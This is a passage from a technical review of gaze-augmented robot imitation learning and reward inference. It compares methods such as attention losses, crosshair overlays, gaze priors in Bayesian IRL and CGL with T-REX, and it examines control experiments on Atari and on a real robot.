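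The action loss in the LIBERO experiments comes from flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into movements by predicting the difference between the two. If the noise and the movements each have a variance of about 1, an untrained network has a squared error of about 2 per predicted number. The gaze term therefore makes up almost all of the loss at the start of training if its weight is 10, but has only a slight effect if its weight is 0.001, mainly when the network could fit the demonstrations by attending to any of several things.

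It is harder to explain why a weight of 0.01 is already too much. One possibility is that the operator's gaze is often a poor target for the current movement, because people look ahead to the next object, watch the gripper, and use peripheral vision for obstacles. In GazeAct, some of the wrist-camera targets are just the centre of the image. The action loss outweighs such targets when the weight is small, but may not when it is larger.

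Neither project tested weights below 0.001, so the best weight could be lower still. They also tested none between 0.01 and 10. Both sweeps favoured 0.001, and the LIBERO results did so before GazeAct appeared, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked the value to suit the robot tasks. The six tasks in GazeAct's sweep slightly overstate the method's benefit, with an average gain of 14.0 points compared with 8.8 for the other 12.

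### Drawing the gaze point on the image

Zhou and colleagues mark the gaze point on the input image with a cyan crosshair. They use the operator's recorded gaze point during training and a predicted point when the robot acts. The crosshair always has the same size and colour, with arms about 12 pixels long in a 224 by 224 image, so only its position carries information. The policy is a π0 model with an unchanged architecture.

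They compared this with π0 fine-tuned without gaze and π0 fine-tuned with the attention loss from March 2026. For the attention loss, they used their own operators' gaze instead of synthetic maps. They trained each policy on 200 demonstrations per task and tested it in 50 rollouts.

| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
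| Stack two cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The crosshair more than doubled the average success rate, and its advantage over no gaze was statistically significant in every task except the towel. The crosshair may help less with the towel because the robot has to follow a changing edge rather than locate an object. A single policy trained on all six tasks succeeded in 49.2% of 120 rollouts with the crosshair, 29.2% with the attention loss and 20.8% without gaze.

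The crosshair also made the policy less sensitive to a change of background. Removing the green backdrop used during data collection cut the success rate in the bowl task from 38% to 22% without gaze, but only from 72% to 66% with the crosshair. New distracting objects hardly affected either policy. The backdrop result comes from a single task, but it is evidence of reduced causal confusion, which GazeAct's altered scenes did not provide.

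A policy trained with the crosshair may keep part of the benefit when the crosshair is removed. In the bowl task, removing it lowered the policy's success rate from 72% to 58%, a drop that could be due to chance with 50 rollouts. The policy still did 20 points better than the one trained without gaze, so it may have learned from the crosshair which parts of the image matter. But another training run might have produced a somewhat different policy.

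In the bowl task, the crosshair conveys only the colour that the instruction already names, but in a form the policy uses better. When the researchers switched the instruction between red and yellow while keeping the scene the same, the attention of the policy trained without gaze hardly changed, while that of the crosshair policy changed much more. Fine-tuned VLA models tend to neglect language because their training data contain many images and movements but few different instructions.

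*Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a system in which gaze determines the goal. A person wearing eye-tracking glasses looks at an object while the robot is working, and the instruction is only to hand over "the outlined object", so the robot needs the person's gaze to choose the right one. This gaze is a live command, though, not evidence about why someone acted as they did in an earlier demonstration.

### Why the results for the attention loss differ

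Compared with using no gaze, the attention loss improved performance on every task in GazeAct but reduced it on two of Zhou and colleagues' six tasks. The average gains were closer, at 10.5 points in GazeAct and 7.0 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The decline in table clearing could be chance, since it was only from eight successes to four and both policies sorted an average of 3.4 of the seven items. The drop from 42% to 20% in towel folding is less likely to be chance.

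The weight of the loss is a strong candidate. Zhou and colleagues kept the original coefficient and report no retuning for their robot or their gaze data. The best value could easily differ, because the strength of the loss depends on how concentrated the gaze map is. When attention is spread evenly over 256 patches, the divergence is 5.5 for a gaze map with all its weight on one patch and 2.8 for a map spread evenly over 16. The synthetic maps combined gaze from neighbouring frames, which tends to spread them out. If the recorded gaze gave sharper maps, the same coefficient would have affected the model's attention more strongly. GazeAct's gain disappeared at a coefficient somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, so even a moderate mismatch might matter.

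Training time may also matter. Zhou and colleagues trained their policies for 20,000 steps, half as many as GazeAct. In the March paper's real-robot tests, the attention loss added only 0 to 4 points after 20,000 steps, compared with 8 to 12 after 40,000. The attention loss may therefore not have reached its full effect when it was compared with the crosshair. Shorter training would explain a small gain better than a 22-point drop.

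Another possible cause is the layer on which the loss acts. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in π0's last few layers collapses onto "attention sinks", tokens that absorb attention whatever the image shows. Attention responded most clearly to the instruction in the middle layers, so a loss on the last layer may act on a map that the model hardly uses for locating objects. However, the March experiments got good results with the loss on the same layer of the same model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

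The gaze data also differ, with GazeAct's targets covering all three cameras and Zhou and colleagues' covering only the head camera. GazeAct's targets come from 20 operators with different habits, so they may depend less on how any one person looks at a scene.

Zhou and colleagues trained each policy with only one random seed, so an unlucky training run could account for much of the towel result. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the crosshair's overall advantage, which appeared in all six separately trained policies and in the joint one. Pani and colleagues did not test a crosshair on GazeAct, so no one has yet compared the two methods with a tuned loss weight and several training runs for each.

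## Inferring rewards from gaze and demonstrations

In most of the robot experiments, an instruction already states the goal, so gaze adds little information about it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), by contrast, has to infer the goal from behaviour. Gaze can help with this only if people who act alike but have different goals also tend to look at different things. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this and some experimental evidence for it, but people also look at things because they are dangerous or hard to judge.

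### Why gaze might depend on reward

In *Eye Movements for Reward Maximization*, Sprague and Ballard (2003) proposed that people look wherever their uncertainty would otherwise lose them the most reward. They simulated a walker with three goals: staying on the pavement, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. The walker earns two units of reward for each piece of litter, one for each step on the pavement and four for each step without a collision. Every 300 milliseconds it can look at what matters for one goal, while its estimates for the other two become less certain.

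Let $Q_i(s_i,a)$ be the long-run reward that the walker can expect for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in situation $s_i$. Let $\bar Q_i(a)$ be the average of this value over the situations the walker considers possible. The expected loss from not looking at what goal $b$ depends on is

$$\text{loss}_b = \mathbb{E}_{s_b}\Big[\max_a\Big(Q_b(s_b,a)+\sum_{i\neq b}\bar Q_i(a)\Big)\Big]-\max_a\sum_i \bar Q_i(a)$$

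The first term is the reward the walker would expect if it could look before choosing an action, and the second is the reward it expects if it must choose now. The eye goes to the goal with the largest loss.

Suppose the walker thinks there is a 5% chance that an obstacle is straight ahead. The penalty is 4 for a collision and 1 for stepping off the pavement to avoid it. Without looking, the walker should go straight on, with an expected penalty of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. If it looks first, it steps aside only when it has to, and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Looking therefore reduces the expected penalty by 0.15. With the same penalties, the reduction is 0.36 if the chance of an obstacle is 12%, and zero if the walker already knows where the obstacle is.

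If the chance stays at 5% but the penalty for a collision is 8 units, the look is worth 0.35. An observer who sees the walker check the obstacle therefore can't tell strong concern from strong uncertainty. The look also doesn't show whether the object is attractive or dangerous, since the walker checks litter to reach it and obstacles to avoid them.

Even so, under this model gaze can carry information about rewards that actions don't. Suppose two people walk straight past a box that turns out to be beside their path. One would hate to hit it and the other doesn't care. Their trajectories are identical, but only the first person had a reason to check the box. Purposeful gaze would also be evidence against a reward that is the same everywhere, which actions alone can't rule out. Under such a reward, uncertainty would cause no loss, so there would be no reason to look at one thing rather than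 another. But gaze can't reveal the reward's overall scale, because doubling every reward doubles every loss and leaves the choice of where to look unchanged.

Sprague and Ballard tested the rule only in simulation. The rule earned 0.034 units per step more than rotating through the three goals, an improvement of 3.6% after subtracting what random movement would earn. This shows that the rule is useful, but it doesn't show that people follow it.

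### Evidence from drivers and walkers

Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues (2012) tested the idea on people in *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements in a virtual driving task*. Participants followed two car lengths behind another car while trying to drive at exactly 40 miles per hour. The researchers told them which task mattered more, and on some drives added noise to the accelerator so that the speed fluctuated.

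The speedometer's share of looks rose from 11% to 29% when speed was the priority. Adding noise raised that share from 24% to 34% on speed-priority drives, but had no detectable effect when the priority was following the other car. As the model predicts, uncertainty attracted gaze only when it concerned something the driver had a reason to care about.

Switching the priority hardly changed the driving itself. Average speed changed by 0.36 km/h and its standard deviation by 0.59 km/h, and there was no significant effect on the distance to the car in front. It would be hard to tell from these averages which instruction a driver had received, whereas looks at the speedometer are a strong clue. This is some of the best evidence that gaze can reveal priorities that barely show in actions, although a full record of the pedal movements might show more than the averages do.

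In the same experiment, a learner that treated time spent looking as a measure of value would wrongly conclude that drivers cared more about their speed when the accelerator was faulty. Of the 24 participants with usable recordings, the researchers left out eight who rarely looked at the speedometer in at least one condition. These people may have judged their speed from the movement of the scene, in which case a learner could infer little from their gaze about how much speed mattered to them.

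*Control of gaze while walking* (Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe, 2017) had people follow a path through a virtual room. Their instructions determined whether they also had to collect floating blue spheres, avoid red cubes or do both. Gaze depended on both priority and uncertainty, and motion did not draw gaze to objects that were irrelevant to the task. But the goals affected one another, whereas the model treats them as independent.

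Tong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which walkers looked more often at pedestrians who sometimes veered towards them than at equally conspicuous pedestrians who sometimes stopped. This is not evidence that the walkers liked the hazardous pedestrians. Similarly, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) report in *Computational elements of natural vision* that hikers look closer to their feet as the ground gets rougher, although their goal of arriving without a fall stays the same.

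One could try to infer a person's priorities from their gaze by fitting such a model to it. Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task*, built a gaze model with one parameter for each task's importance and another for the uncertainty about it. The model closely matched people's gaze in a virtual driving environment. But if a driver looks at the speedometer often, either high importance or high uncertainty may explain it, unless something else in the data separates them. Single looks are also weak evidence. According to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, this kind of theory predicts how gaze statistics change with reward and uncertainty, but may not predict individual gaze shifts well.

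### Separating two rewards that explain the same action

In the ladle task, the robot has to work out whether the ladle's position refers to the bowl or to the plate. Let $R_b$ be the reward for placing the ladle relative to the bowl and $R_p$ the reward for placing it relative to the plate. If both explain the placement equally well, the odds depend only on the prior odds and on the gaze $G_k$ in each demonstration $k$:

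$$\frac{P(R_b\mid T,G)}{P(R_p\mid T,G)} = \frac{P(R_b)}{P(R_p)}\prod_k \frac{P(G_k\mid T_k,R_b)}{P(G_k\mid T_k,R_p)}$$

Suppose people look longer at the object that matters to them, whether that is the bowl or the plate, in 80% of demonstrations. Each demonstration in which someone looks longer at the bowl then multiplies the odds that the bowl matters by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from even odds, the probability that the bowl matters rises to 80% after one such demonstration, 94% after two and about 98% after three. If the person looks longer at the plate in the third demonstration instead, the probability falls back to 80%.

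This calculation treats the three demonstrations as independent. If they come from one person who always stares at the bowl because it is bright yellow, the second and third add no information. If one person in five has such a misleading habit and always follows it, three demonstrations from the same person provide no more evidence than one.

The learner also needs accurate estimates of how often people look longer at an object when it matters and when it doesn't. Suppose the bowl is full and easily knocked over, so that people look at it longer in 80% of demonstrations when it matters to the placement and in 60% when it doesn't. Each demonstration with a longer look multiplies the odds that the bowl matters by only 0.8/0.6, and three of them raise the probability to about 70%. A learner that still assumed 80% and 20% would put it at 98% on the same evidence.

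### The ladle experiment

Saran and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019 with 20 people, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before. After excluding people with poor eye-tracking data, they had seven experts and nine novices for the ladle task. The table held the plate, the bowl of pasta and two cups.

Each person followed both instructions (left of the plate and right of the bowl) in two ways. In the video demonstrations, they placed the ladle by hand in front of the robot. In the kinesthetic demonstrations, they pushed the robot's arm through the movement and marked the important positions. This took two to seven minutes, compared with 1.5 to 25 seconds by hand. Eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze 50 times a second. The researchers counted a fixation on an object if its colour filled most of a circle around the gaze point for more than 100 milliseconds.

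People tended to look more at the object named in the instruction. This tendency was statistically significant in the video demonstrations and when novices moved the robot, but not when experts moved it. People who moved the robot also glanced repeatedly at its gripper. In a separate pouring task, they switched their gaze between objects 12 times as often as in the video demonstrations. Ishida and colleagues later compared demonstration devices and also found that the gripper drew people's gaze.

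#### Adding gaze to Bayesian IRL

Saran and colleagues used these fixation times in Bayesian IRL, which calculates how probable each candidate reward is, given the demonstrations. It assumes that people usually choose good actions. If $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ under reward $R$, the probability of the demonstrations $D$ is

$$P(D\mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{c\,Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{c\,Q_R^*(s,a')}}$$

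A larger $c$ means more confidence that the demonstrator chose well.

A candidate reward for the ladle's position is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, with one bump at the centre of each object and four around it. For the instruction to place the ladle to the right of the bowl, the researchers gave a weight of 0.5 to each of the two bumps on the bowl's right and zero to all the others. For the other instruction, they weighted the corresponding bumps on the plate's left instead. Both rewards are high in the gap between the bowl and the plate, so a ladle placed there fits either instruction.

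The researchers added gaze as a prior belief about the reward:

$$P(R\mid D,G)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R\mid G), \qquad P(R\mid G) = -\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the time spent looking at object $i$, and $w_i$ is the sum of the weights of its bumps. The indicator $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the person looked longer at object $i$ than at object $j$ but the candidate reward gives more weight to $j$, and 0 otherwise.

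The second formula makes sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the probability, and on their poster Saran and colleagues describe it as penalising rewards whose weights contradict the fixation times. It can't be a probability itself, because it is never positive. A reward that fits the gaze perfectly scores zero, and multiplying by zero would erase all the evidence from the demonstrations. Suppose a person looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one. A reward that gives the bowl more weight has no penalty. One that favours the plate has a penalty of 3, which multiplies its probability by $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. If the placement fits both rewards equally well, the probability of the one favouring the bowl rises from 50% to about 95%.

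This penalty is a crude model of gaze. Its formula determines how strongly gaze counts as evidence, without using measurements of how often people look at the object that matters. If the person looks at the bowl only 1% longer than at the plate, the penalty is still 1.01, enough to raise the bowl's probability to 73%. If the person never looks at the plate, the ratio of looking times is infinite.

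Objects that people want to avoid cause another problem. Suppose a demonstrator keeps checking a hot pan while placing the ladle well away from it. The correct reward has negative weights around the pan, so the formula as printed would penalise this reward. The accompanying text refers to the magnitude of the weights, and ranking objects by the absolute values of their weights would solve the problem.

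Multiplying the two factors also assumes that gaze and actions are independent once the reward is known, which is not entirely true because people tend to look where they are about to put something. A person who happens to place the ladle nearer the bowl may look at the bowl more for that reason alone, and the method would then count the same evidence twice.

#### Results with and without gaze

The researchers inferred a reward from either one or five ambiguous demonstrations, then used it to choose ladle positions on 100 simulated tables with the bowl and plate in new places. Policy loss is the value of the best policy under the correct reward minus the value of the robot's policy, so zero is ideal.

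| Demonstrations | Bowl, without gaze | Bowl, with gaze | Plate, without gaze | Plate, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 video | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| 5 videos | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 1 with the robot's arm | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 |
| 5 with the robot's arm | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 |

Gaze reduced the loss in all eight comparisons. With five videos, it cut the loss by 93% for the bowl and 42% for the plate, which gives the average improvement of 67% that Saran and colleagues report.

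Without gaze, the loss was always much higher for one object than for the other, as one would expect if the algorithm settled on one of two equally good explanations. After five videos it apparently favoured the plate, which was nearly right when the instruction named the plate and badly wrong when it named the bowl. The difference between 0.678 and 0.036 therefore probably has little to do with the objects themselves.

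Averaged over both objects, the loss without gaze was between about 0.34 and 0.37 in every row, so five demonstrations of the same ambiguous placement were no better than one. With gaze, the average loss fell from 0.11 after one video to 0.03 after five. It did not fall when people demonstrated on the robot's arm (0.13 after one demonstration and 0.18 after five), perhaps because their gaze was less consistent when they were struggling with the arm.

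This is direct evidence that gaze can add information about a reward. The feature-selection explanation hardly applies, because the algorithm was given the objects' positions and did not have to find them in an image. But the evidence comes from one simple task. Saran and colleagues do not report how much the losses would vary with other demonstrations, and they tested the inferred reward on 100 simulated tables with new layouts but no new people.

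#### Did people just look at the object they heard named?

Every participant had just heard an instruction naming either the plate or the bowl. They may have looked at the plate because they had heard the word "plate", not because the plate mattered to where they were putting the ladle. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since the object named was always the object that mattered.

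The reason matters a great deal if a robot is supposed to learn goals nobody has put into words, but not if it only has to guess which instruction a person received. If gaze follows the words, the robot can't learn unspoken goals from it, and whenever there are words, the robot could listen to them instead.

The wording of an instruction is probably not the only thing that affects where people look. To put a ladle just to the left of a plate, a person has to judge where the plate's edge is, while the exact position of the bowl matters less. Sprague and Ballard's theory would therefore predict more looks at the plate even if the goal were unspoken. In the driving experiment, gaze changed with the noise in the accelerator even though the instruction stayed the same.

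A better test would avoid naming only the object that matters to the goal. Researchers could mention both objects in every instruction, as in "leave the bowl out of it and put the ladle to the left of the plate". Or they could give people a reason to prefer one object without naming it, and ask about the reason afterwards. If people still looked longer at the object that mattered, the result would apply to many more demonstrations.

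### Learning a reward from ranked games

T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, is an IRL method that works with video games. It doesn't need the player's actions, or even good play, but it does need to know which of two recordings is better. A network gives each game state $s$ a score, and training adjusts the network until better recordings have higher totals. Let $S_i$ be the total for a worse snippet $\tau_i$, and $S_j$ the total for a better snippet $\tau_j$. The loss is

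$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \log\big(1+e^{\,S_i-S_j}\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if both snippets have the same total and 0.13 if the better snippet's total is 2 points higher. After training, a program learns to play by trial and error, using the network's scores as its reward.

Saran, Zhang and colleagues added their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) to this training. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{rank} + \alpha\Big[\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\mathrm{CGL}(s)+\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\mathrm{CGL}(s)\Big]$$

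so the network has to rank the snippets correctly while keeping its internal activity close to where the player looked. They used 20 games from Atari-HEAD, with either 30 or 300 minutes of play. Thirty minutes is the minimum because T-REX needs at least two recordings to compare, and each lasts about 15 minutes.

#### What drives the average gain

With 30 minutes of play, CGL raised the game score by an average of 390%, with a standard error of 204%. More than half of this average comes from Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, a gain of 3,567%. Both T-REX policies essentially failed to learn this game, in which behavioural cloning (BC) without gaze scored 1,628 with half as much data.

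The average covers only 16 games, because it leaves out the four where plain T-REX scored zero and T-REX with CGL didn't. The median over the 16 is about 71%, and the mean without Frostbite is 177%. The standard error should also be slightly larger, at about 228%. The reported figure matches the standard deviation of the 16 gains divided by the square root of 20 rather than the square root of 16.

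The number of games that improved is more convincing than the average gain. With 30 minutes of play, the score rose in 15 games, fell in one and stayed at zero in four. With 300 minutes, it rose in 15 and fell in three. The mean gain with 300 minutes was 374%, but most of that came from Demon Attack, and the median was about 36%. The table shows how much the results in individual games depend on the amount of data.

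| Game | T-REX, 30 min | With CGL, 30 min | T-REX, 300 min | With CGL, 300 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 46 | 387 | 53 | 438 |
| Asterix | 5,023 | 66,445 | 15,232 | 17,073 |
| Demon Attack | 3,846 | 6,767 | 463 | 17,589 |
| Frostbite | 1 | 37 | 23 | 208 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 967 | 577 | 314 | 527 |
| Phoenix | 304 | 503 | 4,322 | 2,124 |

Breakout showed the clearest gain, eightfold at both sizes. Saran, Zhang and colleagues blurred parts of the image to see which ones affected the reward network's output. In an example from Breakout, the network trained with CGL responded to the ball, where the player was looking, while the network trained without it did not. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the player's gaze was split between two places, and the network trained with CGL did not respond to both.

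In Asterix, the advantage shrinks from more than thirteenfold to 12% as the data increase. In Demon Attack, the gain looks very large partly because plain T-REX did much worse with ten times as much data. As in the BC experiments, the standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so some of this instability may be due to chance. Choosing the best of the nine values of $\alpha$ by game score would also inflate CGL's results.

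#### Where the information about the reward came from

In this experiment, T-REX learned a reward from snippets that the researchers ranked by game score. The information about what was good therefore came from the game, and the gaze data provided no information about what the players valued.

The gaze term treats both snippets the same way and acts only on the network's last convolutional layer. Later layers turn those features into a score. Reversing the sign of every weight in the final layer would make the network score the worst snippets highest but leave the gaze loss unchanged. CGL can make the network attend to the ball in Breakout, but it doesn't affect whether the network scores losing the ball as good or bad.

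The gaze maps were also predicted from four frames of the game, so they add no information about the individual player's reward beyond what those frames contain. A player who wanted to survive as long as possible might look at different things from one who wanted the most points, but this experiment would rank both players' games by points.

Feature selection is therefore the best explanation for the improvement. To test whether gaze carries information about the reward, researchers could give players different goals and check whether each player's recorded gaze helps to identify the goal without the rankings.

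### Rewards for looking

Some researchers apply IRL to the eye movements themselves. *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats each saccade as an action. The state is everything the viewer can use in the search, including the visual features of the image and a learned representation of the target. The model gets a higher reward when its saccades are more like a person's, and it learns a policy that predicts where people will look next.

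Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a similar approach in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their model on the gaze of people searching photographs for various kinds of object, and it predicted fixation sequences better than the baselines. The inferred reward maps differed with the target and seem to reflect where such objects are usually found. For example, someone searching for a microwave might get a high reward for looking at a kitchen worktop.

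These models infer $R_{look}$, the value of directing the eye somewhere, but a robot acting on a person's behalf needs $R$, the value of what happens in the world. A person can value looking at the worktop highly without wanting a worktop. In Sprague and Ballard's theory, the value of a look depends on $R$ and on the person's uncertainty, so it drops to zero once the person knows what they need to know, even though the goal has not changed.

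The difference matters especially in driving. Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *MEDIRL*, learned a reward from the fixations of attentive drivers to predict where people look in accident-prone situations. They tested the model on DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and their new dataset, EyeCar, and it predicted attention better than earlier models. But looking at a car that is about to cause a collision should earn a very high reward, so a program that used this reward to steer would drive towards the car.

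### Inferring goals while a person acts

More recent work often uses gaze to infer which of several known goals a person is pursuing. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) does this for people who control a robot remotely. The program keeps a probability for each goal and updates it using the operator's control input and gaze. From the gaze data, it uses only fixations, defined as periods of at least 100 milliseconds in which the gaze direction changes by less than 30 degrees per second.

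This is Bayesian inference about what a person wants, and it can be useful because the robot has to help before the movement is complete. Learning a reward from finished demonstrations is a different problem, because they already show which object the operator picked up. Starting from a list of known goals also skips the harder part of reward inference, which is working out what the possible goals are and how the person trades them off.

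*MoGaze* (2020), a dataset of people's full-body movements and gaze, shows how briefly gaze can be useful for predicting an action. Simply choosing the object closest to the line of sight predicted which object a person would pick up next better than networks that combined gaze with body position. This rule worked best about half a second before the pick. After that, people had planned their grasp and were already looking at other objects. A method that adds up fixation times over a whole demonstration, as in the ladle experiment, mixes these later looks with the ones that guided the action.

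Examples of reward inference from gaze in finished demonstrations are harder to find. In 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* described inferring behavioural goals from human attention as an unsolved problem. Ishida and colleagues' summary of earlier work on gaze in robot learning mentions only one study on reward learning, evidently the ladle experiment. The 2021 survey also suggests recording gaze while people evaluate a program's behaviour, since it might help explain their ratings. Gaze during evaluation could be more informative than gaze during a demonstration, because the person is judging outcomes and has no movements of their own to guide.

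*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a related idea to text. It builds on GazeReward, which trains networks to score written responses as people would. GazeReward adds features such as reading times to the text, but a separate model predicts these features from the words. The network learns what people prefer from their choices between pairs of responses, much as T-REX learns from game scores. Gaze features can help the network weigh the words, but predicted reading times add no information about the individual reader beyond what is in the text.

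To learn what a demonstrator valued, a method would have to estimate their uncertainty as well as their reward. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe recent inverse models that attempt this. Ordinary IRL usually assumes that people know the true state of the world. These models instead assume that people act on uncertain beliefs, and they jointly estimate costs, perceptual uncertainty and movement variability. If a driver with a faulty accelerator checks the speedometer, such a model could, in principle, attribute the check to uncertainty about the speed rather than to speed having become more important.

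The calculations are demanding, however. Rothkopf and Hayhoe discuss a search experiment in which people planned two eye movements together, accepting a worse first one to get a better pair. A planning model explained their gaze better than any model that chose one eye movement at a time, as Sprague and Ballard's does. Planning even two eye movements took a lot of computation, and a 15-minute Atari recording contains thousands of them.

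## Control experiments on where the gains come from

A policy trained with gaze usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may have a larger network, benefit from extra video frames that only its gaze predictor receives, or have an additional training term that keeps it from overfitting. A control experiment reproduces one of these differences without human gaze. If the policy still improves by the same amount, the gain did not come from the demonstrator's eye movements.

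### A larger network

AGIL's second pathway, which processes the gaze-masked image, doubles the number of convolutional layers. To measure what the extra layers contribute, Saran, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with the plain image in both pathways. The table shows gains over behavioural cloning (BC) across the 20 Atari-HEAD games, with medians calculated from the individual results. The last row shows their own coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), which barely changes the network's size.

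| Policy | Mean, 15 minutes | Median, 15 minutes | Mean, 300 minutes | Median, 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image in both pathways | 1.0% | −0.3% | 28.4% | 14% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 8% | 52.3% | 9% |
| CGL | 95.1% | 47% | 86.2% | 57% |

With 300 minutes of recordings, the larger two-pathway network achieved more than half of AGIL's average gain without using gaze. Most of the remaining difference comes from Venture, where AGIL scored 330 points and the network without gaze scored 43. Excluding Venture, the average gain is 37% for AGIL and 32% for the network without gaze. AGIL scored higher in nine games, the network without gaze scored higher in ten, and they tied in Breakout. There is therefore little sign that AGIL's gaze maps helped in a typical game.

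The control may even overstate the benefit of gaze, because AGIL's gaze predictor takes four frames as input and can therefore also supply information about movement. Giving the four frames to the plain network's second pathway would have tested this.

Network size cannot explain CGL's results. CGL beat the plain two-pathway network in 19 of 20 games with 15 minutes of recordings and in 15 of 20 with 300 minutes. However, CGL had a tuning advantage over AGIL, because the researchers tried seven weights for CGL's loss but took AGIL's settings from the original work.

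### A map of movement instead of gaze

A program can calculate some useful cues from the video without an eye tracker. In experiments with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which works without recorded actions, Saran, Zhang and colleagues replaced CGL's gaze maps with maps of movement, made by subtracting the first of four frames from the last. They tried the same nine loss weights for both kinds of map.

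With 15 minutes of recordings, the movement maps raised the average score by 134% and the gaze maps by 161%. With 300 minutes, the gains were 213% and 344%. Saran, Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaze provides information beyond the movement visible in the game.

The larger gap comes entirely from Centipede, where plain BCO scored 184 points, the movement version 3,668 and the gaze version 8,391. Across the 16 other games where both gains are defined, the average gain with 300 minutes is 108% for both maps. Gaze did better in four of the 20 games, movement did better in six, and they tied in ten. Many of the tied scores come from policies that probably ignored the screen, so those ties do not show which map was more informative.

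Gaze did better with both amounts of data in Berzerk, Centipede and River Raid, so it may well help in particular games. But gaze-modulated dropout, which uses the same gaze predictions differently, had average gains of 133% and 212%, almost identical to those of the movement maps. How a map is used in training may therefore matter as much as whether it comes from human gaze.

### Random masking instead of gaze

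OREO tests whether gaze is only one of several ways to stop a network from relying on the wrong feature. It first trains a network that compresses each image into a grid of codes from a fixed list. Parts of the image with the same code tend to belong to the same kind of object. While the policy trains, OREO picks codes at random, with no information about which objects matter, and hides every part of the image that has those codes. If the ball is hidden in one training step and the paddle in another, the policy has to learn to use both.

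Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared OREO with their own gaze loss, GABRIL, and with earlier gaze methods, using their recordings of 15 Atari games. For each game and method, they trained eight policies from different random starting points and tested each 100 times. They repeated the comparison with the previous action printed on the images, as de Haan and colleagues had done to provoke causal confusion. The table shows average gains over plain BC under the same conditions, with medians in brackets.

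| Method | Human gaze | Ordinary games | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL (gaze map as an extra image channel) | Yes | −11.8% (−6.1%) | −1.4% (−0.3%) |
| Contrastive loss by Biswas and colleagues | Yes | 1.3% (1.2%) | 0.6% (−0.3%) |
| CGL | Yes | 1.4% (0.1%) | 0.8% (−1.3%) |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% (6.2%) | 8.0% (7.2%) |
| GRIL | Yes | 5.2% (1.8%) | 12.8% (8.6%) |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Yes | 9.6% (7.1%) | 17.9% (15.8%) |
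| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| OREO | No | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
| OREO with GABRIL | Yes | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |
| Gaze-modulated dropout with GABRIL | Yes | 22.7% (21.2%) | 32.7% (27.0%) |

In the ordinary games, random masking did as well as the best single gaze method and better than all the others. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain with those of other methods, so it doesn't mean scores nearly tripled.

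Printing the previous action hurt GABRIL less than OREO. Scores fell by an average of 22% for GABRIL, 31% for OREO and 30% for plain BC. With the printed action, GABRIL beat BC in 14 of the 15 games and OREO did so in 11. One likely reason is that OREO's random masking hides the symbol only some of the time, so the policy can still learn to use it, while gaze marks the symbol as irrelevant on almost every frame because the player is looking elsewhere.

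This is good evidence for feature selection. The players had the same goals whether or not a symbol later appeared on their recordings, so information about those goals should have been equally useful in both conditions. The symbol added one misleading feature, and the gaze method handled it better than the method without gaze.

GABRIL's gain doubles from 13.0% to 27.1%, but this overstates the effect because the BC baseline is lower when the action is printed. As a share of BC's score in the ordinary games, GABRIL's average gain rises only from 13.0% to 16.7%, while OREO's falls from 13.0% to 5.5%. The methods still differ, but gaze became only slightly more valuable in absolute terms.

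The test also favors gaze-based methods unusually strongly. The researchers seem to have added the symbol after recording, so the players never saw it. A real brake light, by contrast, can draw a driver's gaze, and a gaze map would then mark the misleading feature as relevant.

Combining OREO with GABRIL gave a gain of 21.9% in the ordinary games, not far below the sum of their separate gains. This doesn't show that gaze supplies something random masking lacks, because gains can add up even when two methods draw on the same information. Gaze-modulated dropout and GABRIL use the same gaze recordings, yet their separate gains of 9.6% and 13.0% add up almost exactly to the 22.7% they gave together.

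#### Why CGL's gain almost disappeared

CGL improved on BC by 95% and 86% in Saran, Zhang and colleagues' experiments but by only 1.4% in the re-test. The choice of games does not explain the difference. In the 11 games used in both, CGL's average gain in the original experiments was 45% with 15 minutes of recordings and 70% with 300 minutes, compared with 1.8% in the re-test.

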